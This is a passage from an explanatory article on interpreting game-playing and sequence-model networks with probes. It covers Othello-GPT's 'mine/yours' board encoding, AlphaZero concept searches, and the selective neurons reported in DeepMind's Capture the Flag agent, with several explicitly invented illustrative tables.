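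### When the games change along with the agent

When each checkpoint plays its own games, its probe score can change even if its representation does not. F1 is particularly sensitive to this because it depends on how common an event is. Suppose a probe detects 80% of upcoming objectives and raises a false alarm at 10% of other moments. If an objective is coming at 20% of moments, its F1 is 0.73. If the agents learn to defend better and that share falls to 5%, F1 drops to 0.43, even though the probe's detection and false-alarm rates are unchanged.

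Raiman and colleagues do not say whether they scored all versions of OpenAI Five on the same 1,000 games. If they used new games for each version, that could have contributed to the early peak for team objectives. It would not easily explain why the score for enemy objectives kept rising, because in self-play the other side takes every tower that one side loses. In a separate comparison, they replayed the same game, the first against OG, through successive versions, and the predicted chances of winning gradually approached those of the final agent.

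McGrath and colleagues' fixed set of human games avoids the problem. Testing an early and a late checkpoint on each other's games would show how much difference this choice makes. Here are invented AUCROC scores for such a test:

| Network | Games of the early checkpoint | Games of the late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Late | 0.76 | 0.85 |

If we probe each checkpoint only on its own games, the score rises from 0.70 to 0.85. If we probe the networks on the same games, the late network scores only 0.05 or 0.06 higher, so most of the apparent growth comes from games in which the feature is easier to read.

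Lovering and colleagues point out that human chess games differ from the positions AlphaZero meets in self-play, and that their own generated Hex boards have the same disadvantage. Fixed games like these are better for measuring change in the network, but the agent's own games show what it represents in the situations it normally faces.

### Why decodability can fall

Probe scores for some concepts fall as an agent improves. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's representation of threats first became more like Stockfish's threat score and then less like it. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score also became harder to predict from the later layers. In well-trained networks, the probe scores for threats, material and imbalance (a comparison of the two sides' combinations of pieces) peaked in an early layer and dropped sharply in later ones.

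The network may use these concepts for intermediate calculations and then discard them, or it may encode them in a form that a linear probe cannot read. For threats and material, the score may also fall because AlphaZero has come to value them differently from Stockfish, so the label no longer matches what the agent has learned.

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained a six-layer network to predict the next moves of expert agents on a 7-by-7 grid. The experts had to visit coloured cells in a certain order. Each task combined several subgoals from a set of four, and each subgoal was a pair of colours to visit one after the other. The training data did not contain the subgoals, but linear probes could partly recover the current one from the activations. Their accuracy jumped from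 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Kobayashi and colleagues trained probes on checkpoints from 16,000 to 256,000 steps. Probes near the output did worse on checkpoints from after 100,000 steps. The researchers also steered the network through tasks longer than any in the training data by inserting a small linear controller for each subgoal into the middle of the network and switching between the controllers. Unlike the probes near the output, the controllers generally worked better in networks that had trained for longer.

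The two results are compatible because the final layer only has to predict the next move. Two subgoals may both require a step to the left, and once the network has computed that step, it no longer needs to distinguish between them. The subgoal can therefore remain important in the middle of the network even as it becomes harder to decode near the output.

A falling probe score at a single layer is therefore weak evidence that an agent has lost a piece of knowledge. Probing the other layers would show whether the information is still available elsewhere, and a non-linear probe on the original layer would show whether it is now encoded in a different form. If those scores also fall, and every checkpoint is probed on the same games, the network is more likely to have stopped representing the concept as the researchers defined it.

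## What can a linear probe miss?

A low probe score can have causes other than a gap in an agent's knowledge. The hidden state may encode the fact in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover, or the agent may rely on a concept that nobody thought to test. In a game with hidden information, even a perfect player may be unable to know the fact.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

A well-known example comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

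In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves. It is a sequence model, like the networks behind chatbots, not a reinforcement-learning agent. It learns only to predict the next move and gets no reward for winning. The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, without receiving the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

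A network that predicts legal moves this well probably keeps track of the board. To test this, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong for 20.4% to 23.1% of squares, depending on the layer. On an untrained network they were wrong for 26.7% to 28.9%, so training the network seemed to have made little difference. Non-linear probes with one hidden layer were wrong for only 1.7% of squares at the best layer. On the untrained network their error never fell below 25.4%, so the probes' flexibility alone is unlikely to explain the low error. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was non-linear.

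Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the current player, and linear probes then worked almost perfectly. These are the error rates at the best layer:

| Labels | Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
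|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | not tested | 0.4% |

The two sets of labels differ only in whose turn it is. When Black is the current player, "mine" means black, and when White is, it means white:

| Current player | Disc is | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black |
| Black | Yours | White |
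| White | Mine | White |
| White | Yours | Black |

If the network encodes "mine or yours" along one direction and the current player along another, a disc's colour depends on how the two combine. A linear probe then can't detect the colour, just as it can't detect the earlier feature that is true when two units are equal. A non-linear probe can compute the combination, and so could two linear probes, one for Black's turns and one for White's.

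The linear probes' error rate fits this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square but assigned disc colours at random would be wrong on half of the other 47%, or 23.5% of all squares. Both groups found an error rate close to this.

"Mine" and "yours" are the more natural terms for the network, because both colours follow the same rules for legal moves. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Jaderberg and colleagues avoided this problem in Capture the Flag by asking about "my teammate" and "the opponent's base". If they had asked whether the red team held a flag, a linear probe might have failed on an agent that plays for red in some games and blue in others.

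Other researchers have confirmed the linear result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports accuracies between 90.8% and 99.5% for the new labels and finds that a linear probe works even on a single-layer Othello network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on the game and found that they learned very similar board features, so the representation is unlikely to be specific to one network.

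Even with the right labels, probes recovered the board less accurately near the end of the game. Othello-GPT often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it uses a shortcut, since few squares are empty late in the game and most of them are legal moves. If so, the probes may be less accurate because the network hasn't computed every disc's colour, which it doesn't need to do to find legal moves.

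### Why linear codes are common

Nanda and colleagues suggest that networks use linear codes because each unit starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, which makes it easy to pick out any feature that lies along a direction.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) develops this idea for transformers, the type of network used in Othello-GPT. A transformer's parts exchange much of their information through linear maps, and the last step before the output is also a linear map. The paper proves that if such a map reads a feature, the relevant information must lie in the same subspace (a fixed set of directions) in every context. But the proof covers only features that the network reads linearly, so a fact chosen by a researcher may not be linearly decodable.

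In their own experiment, they trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a non-linear network in place of its final linear map. The model answered about 95% of new problems correctly, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20% right. In some training runs, the model still arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. Many game-playing agents also pass their hidden state through non-linear layers before choosing an action, so they need a linear code less than a standard transformer does.

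In a poker network studied in *Emergent World Beliefs*, a linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or two pairs, with about 80% accuracy, while a non-linear probe reached about 98%. This gap is harder to interpret than the one in Othello because the visible cards fully determine the rank, so the non-linear probe may have computed some of it from an encoding of the cards.

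Linear probes can still work well on some non-linear representations. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron for the square of the distance between two objects. They ask whether this is a non-linear representation of distance or a linear one of its square. If distances were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a linear probe on this neuron would predict distance with an R² of 0.94. The AUCROC for "are the objects far apart?" would be 1, because squaring preserves the order of the distances. The Othello probes did much worse because the color that "mine" refers to switches every turn.

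### Concepts that are not on the list

People chose the questions used to probe the FTW agent and the chess concepts used to probe AlphaZero. If an agent learns something not on such a list, its average probe score stays the same.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts of this kind. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it chooses and others that it rejects. The researchers looked for a vector v, with few non-zero entries, that scores the chosen line at least as high as the rejected ones:

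v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations at step t of a line AlphaZero chose and a line it rejected, respectively. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The method needs no human labels because it uses AlphaZero's own choices as labels.

Most of the resulting vectors were of little use, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They took an earlier checkpoint that rarely chose the same moves as the final network, trained it on positions that illustrated one concept, and tested it on other positions that illustrated the same concept. They kept a concept only if the checkpoint could learn it, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could reconstruct those vectors just as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

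Schut and colleagues also compared the activations as a whole, using 17,184 positions from each source. At layer 19, the activations for positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, and those for positions from human games spanned 7,857. The positions themselves were about equally varied (728 directions for AlphaZero and 730 for humans), so the difference arises inside the network. They treat the number of directions as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. It is very rough, since one concept may take up several directions and some directions may correspond to no concept. Still, the extra directions appear in a late layer, well after the layers where most of the human concepts in McGrath and colleagues' plots stop becoming easier to decode.

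Humans could learn the remaining concepts. After four leading grandmasters studied example positions with AlphaZero's moves, they found more of its moves in new positions. In one example, most players would capture with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. The sample was small, and it is hard to say exactly what the grandmasters learned. The concepts often combined familiar ideas in ways that go against traditional chess principles, so a list could include each idea and still miss the combination.

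This search looks only for directions, so it may miss concepts that are encoded non-linearly, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge.

Researchers sometimes find an unexpected feature by guessing. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT also encodes which discs the latest move flipped, and linear probes recovered this with an F1 of up to 0.97. This surprised them because a recurrent network could use the flips to update its board after every move, but Othello-GPT is a transformer, which does not compute recursively.

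Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that such surprises are likely because training favours any distinction that improves a network's output, whether or not people have a word for it. Researchers can look for these distinctions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a small number of features at a time. This requires no labels, but someone must still work out what each feature means, and researchers disagree about how reliably the method finds the features the network uses.

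### Facts that no player can know

Suppose an opponent holds either an ace or a king, and nothing the agent has observed favours one over the other. A perfect player would give each card a probability of 0.5. The agent's hidden state depends only on its observations, so the hidden state and the output of any probe have the same distribution whichever card the opponent holds. A probe therefore scores a random moment when the opponent holds an ace above a random moment when the opponent holds a king half of the time, counting ties as half, which gives an AUCROC of 0.5 however well the agent reasons.

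Usually the agent has evidence in some situations, such as the way the opponent has been betting. Here is an example in which its beliefs are always correct:

| Probability of an ace | Share of all moments | Share of "ace" moments | Share of "king" moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25% | 45% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 5% | 45% |

A probe that reads these beliefs perfectly ranks about 65% of the ace–king pairs correctly and ties on about 30%, so its AUCROC is 0.80. Its R² for the same card is only 0.32. No probe can score higher on unseen games. A higher score would suggest that information about the card had leaked into the observations.

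The highest score a probe can reach varies by feature. In Capture the Flag, an agent can nearly always tell whether it is in its own base, but it often can't tell where an unseen opponent is. A score of 0.80 may therefore be poor for the first feature and close to the best possible for the second.

One solution is to probe for the correct probability of a fact instead of the fact itself. Researchers can calculate that probability only in small problems, like those of Lambrechts and colleagues. In larger games, they have to approximate it, or at least estimate how well an ideal player could do.

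Low scores on hidden facts are hard to interpret. The agents in *SkyNet* play Skyjo, a card game in which each player has a grid of 12 cards, most of them face-down at first, and aims for a low total. Linear probes on the baseline network recovered the number of face-down cards with an R² of 0.75 and the sum of the visible cards with an R² of 0.48. For the sum of the player's own hidden cards and the sum of the opponent's, R² was negative. Probes on the version with extra outputs, which predict the winner and the final ranking, reached 0.08 and 0.17, but only in activations that also included the identity of the player whose prospects the network was evaluating.

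Hidden information cannot fully explain the baseline's result. A negative R² is worse than always guessing the mean, so the probe must have learned patterns that did not hold in the test data. A player can also estimate the sum by counting the face-down cards. Skyjo cards average 5.1 points, so ten face-down cards are worth about 51 points and two about 10. If half of the moments had ten face-down cards and half had two, the count alone would give an R² of about 0.8. The count was decodable from the baseline network, so the failure to decode the sum is puzzling. The probes may have overfitted, since the data came from only 150 games.

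The target in the poker study was equity, the chance that a hand will win, which a player can estimate without seeing every card. The network is again a sequence model, not a reinforcement-learning agent, and it learned from over two million computer-generated hands. The researchers hid all private cards except one player's, then trained a non-linear probe to predict that player's equity. The predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with estimates from simulated games, or about 35% of the variance.

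Decoded equity is weaker evidence of a belief about the opponents than it may seem, because a player's own cards and the shared cards on the table already carry a lot of information about equity. A pair of aces is a strong hand whatever the opponents hold. A better test would keep the visible cards the same, change how the opponents bet, and check whether the decoded equity moves in the right direction. The researchers also plotted the activations and found triangular shapes. They suggest that the corners could be confident beliefs and the inside mixtures of them, but they leave this for future work.

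### Other players' intentions

Another player's goal is also hidden, although its movements gradually reveal it. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to cover three landmarks, with one agent at each. They used linear probes on one agent's activations to predict which landmark another agent would cover at the end of the episode.

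Matiisen and colleagues' first probes had misleadingly high accuracy because the agents had developed favourite landmarks. One agent went to the same landmark in 99% of successful episodes, so a probe could predict its destination without using the activations. The researchers removed these preferences by shuffling the order of the agents in every training episode. Probes on the first hidden layer then had an accuracy of 50% to 70%, compared with 33% for guessing. Probes on the raw observations and on the second hidden layer did worse. The researchers suggest that the second layer discards some of the information because it mainly encodes the agent's own next action.

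Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the agents model one another's intentions, but the probes may be detecting which landmarks are close to an agent. The probes beat guessing at the first time step, when an agent observes only its own velocity and the positions of the agents and landmarks, and an agent will often end up at a landmark near its starting point. Whether one landmark is closer than another is not a weighted sum of the coordinates, which could explain why the probes did worse on the raw observations. A layer with random weights might also make closeness easier for a linear probe to read, and the paper did not report probes on an untrained network. Nor did it estimate the best possible score. The agents may settle who goes where only as they move, so 60% early in an episode could be close to the best a probe can do.

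*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a 2026 blog post about a small proof of concept, describes a task in which starting positions matter less. Two agents on a 9-by-7 grid each have a private goal at the end of one of three corridors, and they lose reward if they collide. A linear probe on one agent's hidden state predicted its partner's corridor with an F1 of 0.34 at the start, which is no better than guessing, and 0.90 five steps later. At the start the partner has not yet moved, so the agent has little evidence of its partner's goal, and the low score is not a failure of the agent.

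The rise to 0.90 is harder to attribute to the agent's own processing, because after five steps the partner may already be in or just outside its corridor, and a probe on the current observation might do as well. The blog post also notes that both agents use the same network, so the decoded intent may be an artefact of their shared weights. An attempt to change the agent's route by editing the decoded direction failed. A cleaner test would train the two agents separately and probe only when the partner's past movements reveal more about its goal than its current position does.

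## How were single neurons that encode game facts found in the Capture the Flag agent?

A high probe score doesn't show whether one unit encodes a feature alone or many units encode it together. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore searched separately for single units that reveal a fact about the game. They found four in the FTW agent, including one they describe as active "if and only if" the agent's teammate was holding the flag.

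### The decision-stump search

The researchers recorded 100 games between the agent and Bot 3, a scripted opponent at the middle of five skill levels. Each game had 4,500 steps, which gave 450,000 hidden states, each with labels from the game engine. For each feature, they fitted a decision stump, which is a decision tree of depth 1. A decision tree classifies cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a stump uses only one, which here is whether the activation of unit k is above the threshold c.

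The fitting algorithm compares all units and thresholds. Each combination divides the moments into two groups, and the algorithm keeps the combination that leaves the groups least mixed. It measures the mixture by Gini impurity. For a group in which the feature is true in a share p of the moments, this is

G = 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

The impurity G is the chance that two moments drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different labels. It is 0 when all labels agree and 0.5 when they are evenly mixed. The score of a split is the average impurity of its two groups, weighted by their sizes.

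Suppose there are ten moments and the feature is true at four of them, which gives an impurity of 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 before any split. Here are the best splits for two invented units:

| Unit | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Weighted impurity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 true, 1 false | 1 true, 5 false | 0.32 | 80% |
| B | 2 true, 0 false | 2 true, 6 false | 0.30 | 80% |

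Unit A's groups have impurities of 0.375 and 0.278, so their weighted average is 0.4 × 0.375 + 0.6 × 0.278 = 0.32. Unit B's upper group is pure and its lower group has an impurity of 0.375, so the average is 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.30. The algorithm selects unit B, which has the lower average, although splitting on either unit gives the right answer eight times out of ten.

The stump then gives each moment the majority label of its group. If the stump's accuracy exceeds 97% over the 450,000 steps, Jaderberg and colleagues call the unit a distinctly selective neuron.

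The algorithm selects the unit with the lowest impurity, but the test requires a minimum accuracy, so the search can miss a unit that would have passed. Suppose a feature is true 10% of the time. Unit C is on for three quarters of that time and never otherwise, so it is 97.5% accurate. Unit D is on for all of that time and wrongly on for another 3.1% of the total time, so it is 96.9% accurate. D has the lower impurity (0.047 against 0.049), so the algorithm selects D and the feature fails the test, even though C would have passed.

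Such near misses are probably uncommon. A more important limitation is that the search returns only one unit per feature, though a second unit might encode the same fact almost as well. A single threshold would also miss a unit that signals a fact with an intermediate value.

### The neurons and when they appeared

The published descriptions report single neurons for three facts: whether an opponent holds the agent's flag, whether the teammate holds the opponents' flag, and whether the agent is respawning (waiting to return to the game after an opponent has tagged it). Jaderberg and colleagues show the respawning neuron in DeepMind's 2019 announcement. The self-play agent had two highly selective neurons.

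The FTW agent's teammate neuron appeared at around 200,000 games, long after many units together had encoded the same fact. Jaderberg and colleagues call this change a "disentangling" of the game state, but they do not explain why it happened. The training objective doesn't require one unit per fact. The LSTM's design may contribute, because each unit has its own gates, which control how much of its stored value carries over to the next step. One unit can therefore hold a yes-or-no fact for many steps while the others change. But the self-play agent also has an LSTM, so this design can't explain why that agent had fewer such neurons.

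The date of 200,000 games may also make the change look more abrupt than it was. If the best unit's accuracy climbed steadily from 93% to 97.1%, the neuron would seem to appear suddenly when it crossed the threshold. The neuron may also have developed in a different agent from the one where the researchers found it, because training replaced the networks of weaker agents with copies of stronger ones. And a distributed code can persist after a single neuron comes to encode the same fact. To check for this, a researcher could remove the neuron from the recorded data and fit a linear probe to the remaining units. If the probe still does well, those units also encode the fact.

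### The comparison with concept cells

Jaderberg and colleagues write that the teammate neuron is "reminiscent of concept cells", and cite a 2012 review by Rodrigo Quian Quiroga. Concept cells are neurons in the human brain that respond to a particular person or place in whatever form it appears. Quanta Magazine's *Concept cells help your brain abstract information and build memories* (2025) describes neurons that fired for both a picture of Oprah Winfrey and her written name. The picture and the name look very different, so brightness or colour can't explain the response.

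The comparison would fit a neuron in the FTW agent if the neuron responded to the same fact through different kinds of evidence. The teammate neuron could instead detect one icon in the on-screen display of flag status. To test which is true, a researcher could hide the display while the teammate carries the flag in plain view, then restore the display and move the teammate out of sight. A neuron that encodes the fact more abstractly should be active in both cases. Jaderberg and colleagues do not report a test like this.

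Researchers can record every unit in the FTW agent's hidden state, so an exhaustive search would find a neuron that encodes a fact even if it were the only one. Finding such a neuron therefore doesn't suggest that others encode the same fact. Electrodes in the brain sample only a tiny part of it, so a successful search there suggests that many other neurons respond to the same concept. For this reason, Quian Quiroga cautions against concluding that the brain has one neuron per concept. If it did, he told Quanta Magazine, the chance of finding that neuron would be "close to zero".

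### Response maps and saliency

Jaderberg and colleagues also drew neural response maps, which show how the whole hidden state responds to a feature. Each map shows the feature's direction in the hidden state as one number per unit. The direction is the average hidden state when the feature is true minus the average when it is false. To position the units, the researchers ran t-SNE on the units instead of on the moments of play, so units with similar activations over a long recording lie close together. They did this separately for the fast and slow LSTMs. The layout is the same for every feature, so a reader can see which groups of units respond to each one.

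A response map does not depend on how common a feature is, because it averages each unit's activity separately over moments with and without the feature. However, it shows the size of a difference, not its reliability. Suppose one unit averages 0.6 when the teammate has the flag and 0.2 otherwise, but varies so much that the two ranges largely overlap. Another unit is always between 0.09 and 0.11 when the teammate has the flag and between 0.04 and 0.06 otherwise. The first unit stands out on the map because its averages differ by 0.4. The second, with a difference of 0.05, is nearly invisible, even though it is a perfect detector that a decision stump would find immediately.

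The researchers also applied gradient saliency, their analysis of sensitivity to each pixel, to single neurons. For a neuron with activation f and a pixel with red, green and blue values, the sensitivity is

|∂f/∂red| + |∂f/∂green| + |∂f/∂blue|

Each term measures how fast the activation changes when one colour value changes slightly. Jaderberg and colleagues calculated this for the four selective neurons. They describe one in detail, the neuron for an opponent holding the flag, whose sensitivity shifted from the opponents to the on-screen information. This is consistent with the neuron using more than one kind of evidence, though a neuron can be sensitive to part of the image without that part having activated it.

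This neuron must belong to the fast LSTM because it is sensitive to the current image. The network's equations calculate the slow LSTM's hidden state from the fast LSTM's hidden state one step earlier, so the current image cannot affect the slow LSTM.

Saliency can miss facts that a neuron holds in memory. If a neuron switched on ten seconds ago, when the teammate picked up the flag, and has stayed on since, the gradient with respect to the current image may be close to zero everywhere. The neuron still encodes the fact correctly, but an earlier image triggered it.

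### What 97% accuracy allows

An accuracy of 97% sounds close to perfect, but how much it demands of a neuron depends on how often the feature is true. The preprint's description of the search mentions no correction for this, although the same researchers used balanced logistic regression for their probes. It also gives no frequencies for the features. The table shows what a unit with exactly 97% accuracy could get wrong if all its errors were misses, or if all were false alarms:

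| Feature is true | Accuracy of always "no" | Positive moments missed, if all errors are misses | Precision, if all errors are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 95% | 60% | 63% |
| 10% | 90% | 30% | 77% |
| 30% | 70% | 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 94% |

For a feature that is true less than 3% of the time, a stump can pass by always predicting "no" while appearing to use a unit. Suppose a feature is true 2% of the time, and a unit is above its threshold at all of those moments and at another 3% of moments. The feature is true at only 40% of the moments above the threshold, so the majority label is "no" on both sides. The stump is still 98% accurate, so the unit counts as distinctly selective, as would a unit with no relation to the feature.

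This could matter for the respawning neuron. If opponents tag the agent four times a game and it waits two seconds each time, it spends 8 of the 300 seconds, or 2.7% of the game, waiting. Any unit would then meet the threshold. The neuron for "an opponent holds my flag" raises a similar concern. The recordings come from games against an opponent that the FTW agent beats almost every time; in a separate test on indoor maps, it won about 100% of its games against Bot 3. Opponents that weak may seldom have held its flag.

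The evidence for the teammate neuron is stronger. Its test would be trivial to pass only if the teammate carried the flag for less than nine seconds a game, which is unlikely for a team that wins by carrying flags home. In fetch, the version without opponents, two FTW agents captured a flag about every eight seconds. The neuron's appearance at 200,000 games also suggests that the test was not trivial, because even an untrained network would have passed if the teammate had held the flag less than 3% of the time. This inference assumes that the researchers used the same test at each checkpoint.

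"If and only if" is a stronger claim than 97% accuracy supports. It means that the neuron is always on when the teammate has the flag and never on otherwise. A stump that just meets the 97% threshold can be wrong at 135 of the 4,500 steps in a game, or nine seconds of play.

Whether nine seconds of errors matter depends on when they occur. Suppose the teammate gains and loses the flag eight times in a game, for 16 changes. If the neuron switches about half a second late each time, it makes around 8 errors per change, or 128 in all, but it would still follow the fact closely. Another neuron with the same accuracy could make all its errors in one stretch of almost nine seconds, staying off while the teammate carried the flag out of sight. That neuron might respond only to a visible carrier.

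A lag of this size would be normal for a unit in the slow LSTM. If the slow LSTM updates every 16 steps, the next update comes on average about 8 steps after a change in the game. A slow unit that was correct at every update would only just pass, so the test favours units in the fast LSTM.

Jaderberg and colleagues plot the distribution of a selective neuron's activation separately for moments when a situation holds and when it does not. A clear gap between the two distributions is better evidence than the accuracy figure because, like AUCROC, it does not depend on how common the situation is. The researchers could also have calculated an AUCROC for each unit, using its activation as the score.

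### Correlated facts and lucky matches

A neuron can pass the test for one fact while encoding another that nearly always occurs with it. The opponents' flag can be at its base, in the agent's hands, in the teammate's hands, or stray. Suppose a neuron is on whenever the flag is away from its base and the agent is not carrying it. This differs from "my teammate holds the flag" only when the flag is stray. If the flag is stray 2% of the time (six seconds a game), the neuron is 98% accurate for "my teammate holds the flag" and qualifies as a neuron for that fact.

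More recordings of the same kind would not expose the mistake, because stray flags would be just as rare in them. A researcher would have to look separately at the moments when the flag is lying on the ground. If the neuron is usually on at those moments, it encodes that the flag is away from base, not who is carrying it.

Searching many units for many features also produces lucky matches. The risk is small for a fact that is true about half the time and changes often, since an unrelated unit has almost no chance of matching it at 97% of 450,000 steps. The risk is larger for rare facts. If a feature is true 4% of the time, always answering "no" is 96% accurate, and a unit needs to detect only a little over a quarter of the positive moments, without false alarms, to exceed 97%. Those moments may come from a few incidents. For example, 4% of 100 games is 18,000 steps, but that is only 60 incidents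 if each lasts 20 seconds. Among hundreds of units, one may happen to be unusually active in 20 of those incidents.

The researchers measured accuracy on all 450,000 steps, the same steps they used to select the unit and threshold, whereas they tested their probes on games left out of the fitting. A stump is far less prone to overfitting than a probe with hundreds of weights, but its accuracy can still be a little too high because it was chosen as the best of many combinations of unit and threshold. Fitting the stump on 50 games and scoring it on the other 50 would remove this bias.

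### Four neurons against two

Jaderberg and colleagues write that the disentangling is "most pronounced" in the FTW agent, which had four highly selective neurons, compared with two in the self-play agent. But the FTW agent's second LSTM may have given its search more units to cover, which would make the comparison less fair. If all four neurons are in the fast LSTM, like the one in the saliency example, extra units in the slow LSTM can't explain the gap.

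The agents' skill may have affected the counts too, because the test is easier when a feature is rarer. Suppose that each agent has an equally good neuron for "an opponent holds my flag". It is on for 80% of the moments when this is true and for 1% of the moments when it is false. In the stronger agent's games, opponents hold the flag 5% of the time, and in the weaker agent's games 20%:

| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
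|---|---|---|
| Feature is true | 5% | 20% |
| Misses, as a share of all moments | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| False alarms, as a share of all moments | 0.95% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy | 98.05% | 95.2% |
| Distinctly selective? | Yes | No |

The stronger agent would get credit for an extra neuron only because it defends its flag better. The bias would be reversed for facts about its own team carrying the flag, since a stronger team carries the flag more often.

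The counts are so small that one neuron scoring 96.9% instead of 97.1% would also change the result noticeably. A list of each agent's best neuron for every feature, with its AUCROC on unseen games, would show whether the FTW agent's neurons are generally more selective or whether two of them just happened to score above the cutoff.

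## What can be concluded from a neuron that responds to one game fact?

If a neuron reliably separates the moments when a fact is true from those when it is false, the fact is linearly decodable, because a linear probe can put all its weight on that neuron. The best linear probe therefore does at least as well as the neuron alone. Three further claims each need separate evidence: that the agent needs the neuron to play well, that the neuron encodes only this fact and no other neuron encodes it, and that training created the neuron. Failing to find such a neuron shows even less, because an agent can encode a fact perfectly without one.

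### A fact that no single neuron encodes

Let a be 1 when the agent's teammate holds the flag and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 when the agent is in its own base and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the two facts are independent and that each is true half the time. The network has two units, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b, and the four possible situations are equally common:

| a (teammate holds the flag) | b (agent in its base) | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ |
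|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A threshold of 0.5 on h₁ misclassifies the flag in the second row, and a threshold of 1.5 misclassifies it in the third. No other threshold does better, so h₁ identifies a with at most 75% accuracy, and the same is true of h₂. But h₁ + h₂ equals 2a, so a probe that weights both units by 1 is always right.

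The decision-stump search in the Capture the Flag study required 97% accuracy from a single unit, so it would miss a fact encoded across several units. So finding two selective neurons in the self-play agent and four in the FTW agent does not show that the self-play agent knew less. The probe scores are better evidence of how much each agent knew.

On a graph with h₁ and h₂ as its axes, the four rows of the table are the corners of a square standing on one corner. If we turn the square by 45 degrees, its sides line up with the axes, and each unit encodes one fact by itself. The turn neither adds nor removes information. In general, if a rotation Q changes the hidden state from h to Qh, a probe with weights Qw gives the same output as before:

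(Qw)·(Qh) = w·h

A rotation can therefore create or destroy selective neurons without changing the results of an ordinary linear probe. It can change the results of sparse probes, like those that McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero, because it can turn one non-zero weight into many.

### Why a network might give a fact its own neuron

If a layer's activations pass only through weighted sums, the next layer can undo any rotation of them, so little in training favors units that each encode one fact over units that encode a mixture. But most layers also apply a non-linear function to each unit separately, and rotating the activations first would change the result. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) say in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that such layers have a privileged basis, meaning that individual units are more likely to be meaningful than arbitrary directions.

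An LSTM's gates have a similar effect, which may help explain the FTW agent's selective neurons. Suppose the agent leaves its base while its teammate still holds the flag, so b falls from 1 to 0 and a stays at 1. If each fact has its own unit, one gate keeps a and another discards b. In the mixed code, h₁ has to fall from 2 to 1 and h₂ has to rise from 0 to 1. Keeping or discarding the old values won't do this, so the network has to compute the corrections. Facts that begin and end at different times may therefore be easier to store in separate units.

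### Units that carry several features

A network can also store more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. For example, two units can encode all four possible places for the opponents' flag:

| The opponents' flag is | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| with the teammate | 1 | 0 |
| with the agent | −1 | 0 |
| at its base | 0 | 1 |
| stray | 0 | −1 |

Unit 1 is above 0.5 exactly when the teammate has the flag, so it passes the decision-stump test for that fact with 100% accuracy. It also encodes whether the agent has the flag, because it goes negative when the agent does. The code works because only one of the four facts can be true at a time. If the agent and its teammate could both hold the flag, their contributions to unit 1 would cancel out and the network would no longer encode either fact.

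Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of superposition in language models using k-sparse probes, which are linear probes that can use at most k neurons. They set k = 1 to search for a single selective neuron, and raised k to see how many neurons a good readout needs. They applied the method to more than 100 features of text in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

One group of features was compound words such as "social security", whose two words mean something different together than apart. The researchers looked for neurons that respond to the pair but not to either word in other contexts. Many neurons seemed almost perfect at this, but on a much wider range of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases, some of which activated them more strongly than "social security" did. The sum of three such neurons still separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything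 else in the data, because each neuron responded to different unrelated phrases.

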